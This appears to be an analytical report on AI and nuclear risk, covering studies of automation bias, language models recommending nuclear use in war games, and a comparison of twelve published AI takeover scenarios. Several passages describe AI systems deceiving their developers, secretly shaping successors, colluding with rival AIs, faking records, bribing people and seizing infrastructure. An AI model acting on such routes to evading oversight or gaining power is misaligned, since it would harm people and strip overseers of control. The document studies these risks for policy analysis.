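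### People who take advice from machines

"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He expects models to shape decisions by advising the people who make them. In that case, a model's bad recommendation would do harm only if someone followed it.

Psychologists use "automation bias" for excessive trust in a machine's output and "algorithm aversion" for unjustified distrust of it. Petrov was right to distrust his satellites. But in 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner and shot the airliner down.

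Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured both tendencies in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet tried to identify a target in an imagined military task, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same task. They had reason to think that officers under pressure to act fast might rely too heavily on a machine, but also that training might protect them from doing so.

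The cadets were less prone to bias than the public and judged more accurately when to trust the algorithm. West Point teaches all its students about military AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this probably helped, though their design cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the cadets they contacted completed the survey, and those most interested in the subject may have been more likely to take part.

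This is encouraging for ordinary military uses of AI, but it is weaker evidence about a nuclear alert. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, wrong answers had no consequences, and the cadets are decades away from the rank at which they might advise a president. The president, who makes the decision, may have had no such training.

Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people more often trusted a system too much when its accuracy was always high than when it varied. Improving a warning system could therefore make its rare mistakes harder to catch. An officer whose software had been right every day for ten years would have less reason than Petrov to doubt it.

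A second worry is that advice from AI makes leaders more aggressive, even if they do not trust it blindly. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper on AI in nuclear command, argues that such systems may do this partly by speeding up decisions to use force. The cadet experiment cannot test this claim, because the cadets identified targets and did not choose whether to fight. The results from language models make the claim plausible for at least that kind of AI. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in two runs out of five, the options a leader sees could depend on which run a staff officer uses.

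### Threats that a machine would carry out

The experiments so far give governments good reasons to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch, but research on coercion has found a reason to automate it. A sane leader who had threatened a country that could retaliate after a nuclear strike would back out at the last moment. If a machine will launch automatically, the leader can't back out, so the threat is easier to believe.

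Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on members of the British Parliament and the British public, using their scenario of a Russian invasion of Estonia. Respondents found Russia's threat against NATO more credible, and were more willing to back down, when the threat relied on an automated launch system.

The evidence that automation affects whether people give in to a threat is weaker than the evidence that it makes the threat more credible. *Out of the Loop Again*, a 2025 preprint by Schwartz and Horowitz, reports a second study with a harder test. Automation again made the threat more credible, but its effect on whether people would give in was not statistically significant, though it was in the expected direction. Controlling for respondents' politics, education and gender did not change the main results. The preprint also reports that explicit nuclear threats, especially automated ones,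 have downsides for the state that makes them.

Survey respondents accept the machine's existence as part of the scenario, but a real government would have to be convinced of it. As with the human control pledges, outsiders could not check whether software or an officer controlled the launch, so a state could bluff about automation and its enemies could suspect a bluff. The state would also have to disclose the system. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not have frightened anyone into a concession.

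The motive to delegate therefore applies mainly to a government that wants to take something by force, expects resistance from a nuclear-armed opponent, and is willing to be seen breaking a widely shared norm. The motive can also be defensive. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead-hand system to deter a nuclear attack, as Schwartz and Horowitz note.

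The plan would also depend on who received the threat. British respondents became more willing to give in, but Payne's models usually did not back down in response to nuclear moves. A game between two copies of Claude, which treated each other's threats as credible, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. If the threatened country also took advice from a language model, a more credible threat might only make the war start sooner.

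### Exercises with an AI out of control

In all these experiments, AI works for a state as its leader, adviser or launch mechanism. RAND, an American research organization, has made AI the opponent in tabletop exercises, where people discuss how they would respond to an imagined crisis. According to Girven, RAND ran 52 of these exercises in about a year, using nine scenarios about very advanced AI.

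*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Each run lasted two hours and had 10 to 16 participants, who played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hit the United States and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set about a week later, investigators had traced it to AI agents that no one controlled. The agents were spreading through computer networks around the world for unknown reasons. They had gained control of some robots and drones, as well as systems that run water and power supplies.

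Participants found that their response depended almost entirely on who they thought was attacking. The actions they would take against China were incompatible with those they would take against terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if the attacker was an AI that had already spread so widely. Participants asked for a plan written before the crisis, backup communications and infrastructure, and faster ways to analyze AI systems.

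Nuclear weapons do not appear among the report's key takeaways. The attackers in the story had no missiles, and participants asked for ways to find compromised machines, shut them down and keep essential services running. However, the problem of attribution is relevant to nuclear risk, because participants had to consider a response in the first turn, while China was still a suspect. A government in that position could retaliate against a nuclear-armed state for something an AI had done.

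Four discussions cannot establish how a government would behave. The scenario's writers also decided in advance how far the AI had spread, so participants who judged it almost unstoppable were partly reacting to that decision. RAND has since run similar exercises with serving officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in an AI-related crisis.

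In the Robot Insurgency scenario, AI has abilities that the models in the language-model experiments lacked. Payne's models started with a nuclear arsenal and chose from a fixed menu of 30 actions, none of which let a model copy itself to other computers or seize a power grid. Such an experiment can measure how readily a model launches when given the choice, but it could not have recorded a takeover without a launch, because the models had no way to attempt one.

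## What gives AI its power in published takeover scenarios

People who write AI takeover stories have more freedom than Payne's models had, because they can give the AI any source of power they find believable. If a takeover required launch authority, most of these stories would include it.

Machines have authority that could include nuclear launch in only one of twelve takeover stories from six published works. In a second version of that story, humans decide and the ending is the same. The stories differ in what gives the AI its power, who hands that power over, and what part nuclear weapons play.

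### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as fiction, is the most detailed of these stories. In it, an invented American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival to build AI that can do AI research. By autumn 2027, OpenBrain's researchers have found signs that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using it, partly because the Chinese rival is only two months behind. This vote leads to "race", one of the story's two endings.

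Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 soon becomes superintelligent, far more capable than the best humans in every field. It first gains power by giving good advice. Senior officials, members of Congress and military leaders talk to it for hours a day, and it earns more freedom to act by solving their problems. A coup might succeed, but humans could probably still switch it off, so it mostly follows the rules and trades favors as a lobbyist would. In the story, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their own future, though the great build-up of robots and weapons has not yet begun.

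In AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the American AI Agent-5 tells the US military in 2028 that China is using AI to develop drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and missile interceptors, and to prepare a nuclear first strike. It promises to deliver weapons within a few months that can withstand all of this. The Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Despite their discomfort, American commanders agree to take humans out of the loop. The scenario does not specify which weapons this covers, but nothing later in the plot requires an AI to launch a nuclear missile.

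Both governments then create special economic zones, where they waive the usual regulations and an AI plans the economy. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Workers build factories by following Agent-5's instructions on their phones and augmented-reality glasses, and most of the output goes into building more factories. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that he is skeptical of such fast automation, though he has only general reasons for doubting his colleagues' research.

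By 2029 both countries have new interceptors and new long-range nuclear missiles that are harder to intercept. The two AIs propose a peace deal under which a single successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both and work for the good of both countries. International monitors watch the replacement, but the two AIs have made their own bargain with each other, and Consensus-1 inherits their goals. For a while people live very well. Leaders keep their offices, most workers collect a generous basic income, and trust grows each week that nothing bad happens. In 2030 the robot economy needs the land that humans occupy. Consensus-1 kills most people with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors, including sailors on submarines.

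In this plot, fear of a nuclear first strike helps Agent-5 persuade the generals, and missiles are part of the arms race that justifies the factories, but nobody fires a nuclear weapon. The United States and China could therefore both keep their Lima promise about nuclear launch throughout the story. The broader understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting would be harder to keep, because it would probably forbid what the American commanders agree to in 2028. That understanding is vaguer than the Lima promise, but it would matter more here because it covers all military force.

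Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that human defenses would also improve. If medicine had cured cancer and aging by 2029, he would expect people in 2030 to have a wearable device that protected them against any infection. He accepts that this would not stop some of the scenario's other weapons, such as mosquito-sized killer drones. His objection is strong against the biological weapon but weaker against the takeover, because by then the AI, Consensus-1, controls most advanced industry and could decide who gets the devices. Buterin expects people to be able to make much more locally, without global supply chains. The strength of his objection therefore depends largely on whether people would still own advanced machines that the AI did not control.

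Another weak point is China's behavior in late 2027. Alexander compares superintelligence to a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and reasons that a country about to lose the race might do something drastic, such as bombing its rival's data centers. In the race ending, China's leader understands that American AI could soon bring down his government. He offers large concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, but the United States refuses. China, which has nuclear weapons, then keeps racing. A real government in that position might threaten war, and this would be one of the last moments when such a threat could still change the outcome.

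### Winning by numbers

*AI 2027* depends so heavily on Agent-5's intelligence that anyone who doubts superintelligence is possible can dismiss the whole story. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI systems could defeat humanity even without superintelligence. He assumes that they can do what a person working remotely at a computer can do and that they all cooperate to overthrow humanity, leaving aside why they would want to.

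The argument begins with a difference in cost. It takes far more computing power to train an AI system, or develop it in the first place, than to run one copy of it. Whoever trains the first human-level system will therefore have enough computing power to run a very large number of copies. To estimate how many, Karnofsky uses a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing such AI might need. He assumes that the system arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10^30 calculations, and that one copy needs 10^14 calculations per second:

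10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power used to train the AI could run about 300 million copies of it for a year each. That would be more than 100 times the number of active and reserve members of the US armed forces, and equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each machine. Their number might soon reach billions.

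The figure depends on two uncertain inputs. Karnofsky assumed that running a copy takes about a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate. At her central estimate, the same amount of computing would run about 30 million copies, which is still more than ten times the size of the US armed forces. He notes that using her central assumptions throughout would give a higher number than his, but for a system that arrives later. The number of copies would therefore be huge even if either input is far off.

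A huge population of copies would still run on servers that humans could switch off or bomb. Karnofsky argues that the AIs would need what he calls a headquarters, meaning property where they could safely run servers and build military equipment. They could get people to rent it for them through payment, deception or threats. They could also fake the records of the company that runs them, so that they appeared to its managers to be doing ordinary, profitable work. If they already operated drones for an army, they might defend territory themselves, or offer a government their help in exchange for protection.

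Once an AI headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. It might deter them without having nuclear weapons. The AIs could then build up their forces until they were ready to attack, with help from AIs elsewhere that had seemed loyal.

Karnofsky expects AIs to get most of their power from humans, because using AIs is profitable. Companies would run hundreds of millions of copies and give them control of vehicles, robots and possibly military aircraft. He doubts that restricting human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers would be enough to prevent a takeover, because a single system could hack into a few servers, copy itself and earn money to rent more.

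The argument's weakest assumption is that the AIs would cooperate. Different companies and governments would own them, and might use some to watch the others. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power would not help if the AIs had different goals from humans and were willing to work together. That is true, but it again assumes that they would cooperate. Without a shared goal, the 300 million copies would be a very large workforce split among competing employers.

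### Power handed over in the course of business

Agent-5 plans its takeover, and Karnofsky's AIs wait for a chance to strike together. Other writers think humans could lose control without such a plan. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes two slower processes and rejects the usual picture of a malicious system that takes its creators by surprise.

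In the first scenario, people use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure, and the measures gradually stop matching what people want. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints might suppress complaints and hide its failures. People keep getting richer, so experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. Some countries try to slow down, but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

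In the second scenario, training produces some AI systems that seek influence. They behave well as long as doing so brings them more influence. Eventually society depends so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover if many failed together, and the influence-seeking systems then have no more reason to behave well. Christiano thinks the collapse would probably come during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack, when people are least able to respond.

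He also describes a takeover without any visible catastrophe. As armies, police forces and ministries automate, military leaders might one day give an order and find that nothing happens, and their attempts to respond could fail in the same way. If human crews still had to launch the missiles, an order for a nuclear strike might be one of the last that worked, but a strike would do little to help a president regain control of the tax office or the power grid.

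On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a future in which humans have delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees". He argued that people could not simply reverse this, because they would have no other way to get the work done and the system would be strong enough to stop anyone who tried.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by Berkeley AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a scenario in which businesses adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, manufacturing and energy begin to trade mainly with one another, until they can operate without any human input. Critch calls this network the production web. It sells people excellent goods at very low prices, which makes it nearly impossible to prove in court that it harms anyone. By the time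 people realize that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies slowly use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need.

Critch tells this story several times with different details. Software replaces the managers first in one version and the engineers first in another. In a third, banks keep up with the companies by automating, and regulators demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and their economies boom, so the strict countries relax their rules or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but doing so would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

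Critch retells the story to show that competition produces the same result whoever carries out each step. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. If he is right, reserving one step for humans, such as nuclear launch, would not help much while competition automated everything else. But the retellings don't show that the real process would be so robust, because Critch chose how each one ends. Strict regulation fails in the third version because he has some countries defect, though real countries have sometimes agreed on common rules.

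*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) generalizes similar ideas. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Workers receive around 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did the work, workers would lose most of that income, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens.

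People might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but companies that profit from AI could make this harder by spending some of their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot meet their basic needs. The process does not require an AI that seeks power or a sudden jump in ability.

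*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption needs defending, because hungry people revolt and a war could destroy the few plants that make advanced chips. Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance might fail to form, but they give less reason to think that nothing else would interrupt the process.

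*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) presents the most extreme version of the economic story. It has one story for each of five ways that omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, might happen. In the first, nobody intends it. Robots become popular companions, win legal rights, take most jobs and eventually hold political office. When solar panels become more profitable than crops, landowners stop farming, and most people starve. Some fight back, but the machines greatly outnumber them.

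### Robot armies and the people who command them

AI could also give decisive power to a person, a possibility that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and these people can refuse. A leader who replaced them with AI systems would no longer need their cooperation. A president could order the military to build systems that put his commands above the law. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that the army then bought, or a few people at an AI company could keep its most capable models for their own use.

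Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar study humans who seize power, so their work is not one of the twelve stories. It still matters for the pledges, which require human control but do not restrict how the person in control gained or kept power. A president who carried out such a coup would already have the legal authority to order a nuclear launch, and a human would still make every nuclear decision.

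In one of Critch and Tsimerman's other stories, companies gain armies. Robots mine the materials and build more robots, so the companies no longer depend on anyone else for production. Their employees become more loyal to the company than to their country. One company destroys some foreign spy drones and launches a counterattack without permission, and its government sends in the police and then the military. Fighting spreads to companies around the world. One of them releases a biological weapon, planning to bargain with its private vaccine, but the bargaining fails and most people die.

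Only one of the five stories has an AI that sets out to seize power. To make sure nobody can switch it off, a social media system bribes and frightens an employee of another company into handing over a copy of a more capable AI. Together, the two systems take control of the internet and many of the world's robots. A large minority of humans accept them as their new government and win a world war on their side. The AIs keep the survivors comfortable until a robot economy can run without humans.

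The theft is hard to take seriously as a forecast, since a robot arranges it with a bag of cash. Critch and Tsimerman wrote the stories to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and they present them as possibilities that humans can prevent. The role of human supporters is more believable, and Karnofsky also gives them an important part. An AI with enough human allies could use their weapons and territory without having to capture either first.

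The scenario about individuals has the least to do with a takeover, because nobody rules afterwards. In it, small groups who want to end human life rehearse their attack with AI systems in simulated worlds until it works.

### Nuclear disarmament and automatic retaliation

Critch's 2021 post also contains a fast version of the production web that involves nuclear weapons. Trading software runs organizations that have no human managers. Within months, these organizations have deals with nearly every major company and win over the public with free houses and food. At the start of the second year, one of them brokers an agreement with the leaders of every nuclear-armed country to get rid of all nuclear weapons. Armed drones visit some of the leaders "to encourage their compliance", and the public celebrates. Automated factories then spread across the Earth's surface.

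In this scenario, the AI uses conventional weapons to compel humans to make a deal. The plot assumes that humans control the nuclear arsenals, because otherwise the AI would not need a deal with them. A pledge to keep that control would not stop leaders from disarming, either voluntarily or under threat.

Another story in the post, "Flash War", is about automatic retaliation. Two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, which might be nuclear arsenals or fleets of autonomous weapons. In the first version, each country sets its system to annihilate the enemy automatically if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In the second, people monitor the system's output and have public instructions to retaliate if it reports an attack. The system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack, the people follow their instructions, and everyone dies.

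Critch uses the two versions of the story to argue that the underlying danger is deterring great threats with great threats, whoever carries them out. This is partly right, but the second version works only if the people obey. Petrov had instructions too, and he did not follow them. A human in the loop who was free to doubt the warning would make a flash war less likely, though not impossible. A pledge not to delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI would help more in this story than in any of the others, but the story is about accidental war, and no AI in it gains power over anyone.

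Critch and Tsimerman describe a slower kind of automatic escalation with drones. Countries rely less on trade as robots make them self-sufficient, so they have less to lose from war. They station millions of drones along their borders. Human operators cannot direct so many at once, so AI takes over almost all control. Leaders who want to look tough in negotiations program stricter red lines into the drones. When one side crosses a line, the other side's fleet immediately strikes back and crosses a further line. Leaders who try to reverse the process appear weak, and the fighting grows into a world war that kills nearly everyone.

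This plot involves no nuclear weapons, so a ban on AI launch decisions would not affect it. The danger resembles the one people fear from automated nuclear systems, that machines will respond before anyone can check whether the first move was a mistake. Governments have promised for years to keep that kind of automated response out of nuclear launch, but the drones in this story get it through ordinary decisions about border defense.

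### The twelve stories compared

The table gives the answers for all twelve stories.

| Story | What gives the AI its power | Who hands it over | Part played by nuclear weapons | Would the plot fail if only humans could launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Officials' trust, then robot factories and drones | Oversight committee, military, investors | Fear of a first strike; arms race with missiles and interceptors | No |
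| Cold Takes (Karnofsky) | Number of copies and the resources they gather | Companies and human allies | None | No |
| *What failure looks like* | Society's dependence on automated institutions | Businesses and governments | None | No |
| Critch, production web | Control of production | Managers, customers, regulators | None | No |
| Critch, fast production web | Business deals, then factories and drones | Companies and heads of state | AI brokers worldwide disarmament | No |
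| Critch, Flash War | Authority to retaliate, or trust in its warnings | Two governments | One of the weapons the two sides might hold | Yes in one version, no in the other |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Cheaper and better work and decisions | Companies, states and consumers | None in the economic argument | No |
| Critch and Tsimerman, unintended | Jobs, legal rights and political office for robots | Employers, lawmakers, voters | None | No |
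| Critch and Tsimerman, states | Drone fleets with programmed red lines | Militaries | None | No |
| Critch and Tsimerman, companies | Robot fleets that serve their owners | Company leaders | None | No |
| Critch and Tsimerman, individuals | Skills practiced in simulations | Small groups of attackers | None | No |
| Critch and Tsimerman, AI | A stolen AI system, captured robots, human supporters | A bribed employee, then the supporters | None | No |

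Eleven of the twelve plots would run the same way if only humans could launch nuclear weapons, and so would one of the two versions of the twelfth, Flash War. Four of the stories, Flash War and the ones about states, companies and individuals, end in mass death without an AI taking control. The other eight describe AI systems gaining power over humans, and none of them requires humans to give AI control of nuclear launch.

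The twelve stories are less independent than their number suggests. They come from five sets of authors, because Critch wrote eight of them, alone or with Tsimerman. These authors also read one another. Karnofsky refers readers to Christiano for a more detailed version of his scenario, and Critch and Tsimerman list both *AI 2027* and *Gradual Disempowerment* as related work. Critch's post credits Alexander with the idea of an "ascended economy", a network of companies that runs without humans, and Alexander later helped write *AI 2027*. Other researchers build on the stories. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, bases its flowchart for gradual loss of control on a published scenario of this kind. If the first few authors overlooked an obstacle, the later ones could easily have overlooked it too.

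Some of the stories took much more work than others. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for an accurate prediction, ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from more than 100 people. Even so, they thought AI progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in their story, and they compared their task to predicting the course of a third world war. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written. Christiano writes of his own work that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely.

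Stories can test a claim that something is necessary. A single coherent story in which AI takes over without launch authority would be a good argument against the claim that it needs that authority. Several of these stories are coherent enough for that, at least in how the AI comes to control factories, companies and armies. They provide no evidence of how probable such a takeover is.

The scenarios are much less complete about what people with nuclear weapons would do in the meantime. Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat the combined forces of the whole world, but he does not discuss nuclear forces. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the submarine crews survive the biological attack, and nothing more happens to them until the drones arrive. No government in any of the twelve stories threatens an AI with a nuclear strike.

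## Arguments about whether human-held nuclear weapons would stop a takeover

These takeover stories leave out the nuclear threat, which is a serious gap. A government that still has its nuclear weapons can destroy the cities and factories of anyone who defeats its army. Even an AI that controlled every drone factory and won every battle would therefore seem to have to stop short of anything that humans would fight a nuclear war to protect. If so, the human control pledges would protect people from much more than an accidental launch.

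The argument that human-held nuclear weapons would stop a takeover is strongest when one state threatens another. It is weaker when the AI and the people it threatens are in the same country, and weaker still if AIs in rival countries work together.

### The veto between states

In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed politics because a state can use them to devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive an attack by a determined great power. Today North Korea can deter an invasion on its own, and Kim Jong Un has not given up his weapons program despite the huge American lead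 in soldiers, tanks and warheads.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the prize. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the result depends heavily on which side cares more. A government fighting for its survival usually cares more than its attacker.

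AI-run factories and drone swarms would make a state much stronger militarily, but they would help it less in a nuclear standoff, where the outcome depends on how much risk each side will accept. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that mutual deterrence will probably survive AI. Discussing the article on the podcast 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power but still cannot make it do much that it strongly opposes.

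Some people who take superintelligence seriously accept the same test. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) say that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if military capability jumped too fast for rivals to keep up and the new capability undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. They assume both will happen, without trying to show it, because advocates of an AI race assume so. They then argue that the race would be disastrous for the countries in it.

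Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicts that the military advantage from advanced AI would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", partly because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. They also quote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn of a "strategic monopoly", where one state could reshape world affairs on its own terms. Subnuclear dominance is a weaker position, where one side would win any contest fought without nuclear weapons but could not stop the other side from using them. The veto objection is that subnuclear dominance cannot become a strategic monopoly while the loser's nuclear weapons survive. Nine countries have such weapons, so an AI that wanted to rule the world would face up to nine separate vetoes.

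### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear state

An attacker could remove the veto by destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, by shooting down whatever the rival launched, or by cutting the networks that carry the launch order. Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that each would be very difficult, even with much better AI.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks almost all radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but modern ones are very quiet and the ocean is noisy. AI could combine sonar with data from magnetic sensors, which can detect a steel hull, and from satellite radar, which might pick up a faint wake on the surface. But the search area is tens of millions of square miles, and the defender can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. The attacker would also have to find every submarine at once, because a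 single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks, which seem easier for AI to find. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. Software trained on pictures of the trucks, many taken at parades in Beijing, could greatly shrink the area that an attacker would have to search and bomb. However, the defender can hide roads under netting, build decoys or drive the trucks faster, all without advanced AI.

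Missile defense has to hit objects that move at about 20 times the speed of sound, usually within half an hour of launch. Winter-Levy mentions an American proposal to spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Decoys are also much cheaper than interceptors. Aschenbrenner's robot factories could make interceptors very cheap, but a nuclear bomb doesn't have to arrive by missile. Fearon points to Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing, and suggests that a government facing a near-perfect missile defense could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance.

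Cyberattacks on command networks are the hardest threat to assess. Even a short delay to a launch order might give the attacker time to hunt for missile submarines and trucks. Governments protect these networks with backup systems that use different software, and an attacker could not test malware on the real target without risking discovery. Retaliation also may not depend on the networks. British submarines, for example, carry a letter of instructions from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

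In every case the attacker must be nearly certain that a plan nobody can rehearse will work. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that no computer could solve the problem of combining all the sensor data. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far, but the case for deterrence does not depend on Geist being right, because a president who doubts the plan has a good reason not to try it.

Experts disagree about how certain an attacker must be of destroying an entire arsenal. Most academic theorists think it would be pointless to destroy 90% of an arsenal if the other 10% could still devastate the attacker's cities. But the US government has long held that losing two cities would be much better than losing 20. An AI that had gained control of a state might accept even more damage, because it might not care about the cities at all.

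The argument that human-held nuclear weapons would stop a takeover depends on the AI being deterred by them. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out that deterrence requires an opponent that notices threats, weighs consequences and changes its behavior to avoid punishment. They wrote the paper for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, and they doubt that a powerful AI outside human control would respond this way. I would not rule it out for an AI that needs power stations and chip plants, since a government could aim its missiles at those.

 

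Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument also assumes that defenders have time to respond. They accept that a very sudden advance in AI could create a dangerous period before rivals adapt. Rivals would see millions of new sensors in the ocean or a huge missile shield, but they might not notice that an enemy had become much better at analyzing data it already collected. Even so, the enemy's armed forces would need time to test and trust the new capability.

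Generous and colleagues worry more about how slowly defenders can change their nuclear forces. The United States began building the first of its next generation of missile submarines, the Columbia class, in 2020 and should finish it in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, including some the United States developed but never deployed, though they admit this could start an arms race. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) also warns that a large enough lead in AI could put deterrence at risk.

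The defenders have the stronger case as long as AI improves slowly enough for them to keep up, because their countermeasures are cheap and a single mistake would ruin the attacker's plan. A sudden jump in AI capabilities would make the outcome much harder to predict. But an AI that gained power gradually might never need to disarm anyone.

### Salami tactics

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in. If his parents allow that, he stands up, then wades a little deeper, and eventually swims. Schelling called this salami tactics, because the child takes what he wants one thin slice at a time and no slice seems worth a fight.

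A nuclear threat is especially vulnerable to salami tactics because carrying it out would be so terrible. No president would start a nuclear war because a ministry had automated its supply depots or an AI-run company had bought another port. Armed force can also be used in small steps. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that small autonomous drones could do a great deal of harm without clearly crossing a nuclear red line. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* lists recent conventional attacks on Russia, Israel, India and Pakistan that those countries' nuclear weapons did not prevent.

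A government could respond to a takeover that proceeds in small steps by announcing in advance that it would treat AI control of certain weapons or power stations as an attack. Anyone who then took such a step, however small, would be defying an explicit warning. The American garrison in West Berlin served a similar purpose. It was too small to stop a Soviet invasion, but an attack that killed those soldiers would have made a wider war hard to avoid.

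Deterrence requires both sides to be able to recognize the red line. Generous and colleagues point out that nobody knows what states' red lines on AI are, or how a state would react to an attack on its data centers. A red line about AI control is also harder to recognize than a border, because an official may sign every order while software writes all of them, and people could argue for years about whether the AI was in control.

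Fearon's auction offers another way to resist small steps. A leader who would not start a nuclear war over a port might still put bombers on alert, accepting a small risk of war in the hope that the other side would back down. The veto therefore gives the leader options between surrender and nuclear war. But the leader must know whom to threaten, and a takeover by permission may have no obvious opponent. For example, the mayor who approved the port sale and the company that made the offer would both say they were doing ordinary business.

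### How many steps it takes: an illustration

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the size of a takeover's steps affects a leader's decision about using nuclear weapons. Suppose the leader rates the harm of losing everything to a takeover at L = 100 and the harm of using nuclear weapons at K = 40, and so would rather fight a nuclear war than lose everything. The takeover happens in n equal steps.

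A leader who considers each step alone compares the loss from that step with the cost of nuclear use, and acts only if

L/n > K

If the takeover happens in one step, the loss is 100, which is more than the loss of 40 from using nuclear weapons, so the leader uses them. With two steps, each loss is 50, and the leader still uses them. With three, each loss is about 33, so the leader never uses them and eventually loses all 100. If the loss from using nuclear weapons were only 10, it would take ten steps to avoid a nuclear response.

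A more far-sighted leader considers where the step might lead. Let p be the chance that the step leads to a full takeover, and s the chance that nuclear use would stop it. This leader acts if

s × p × L > K

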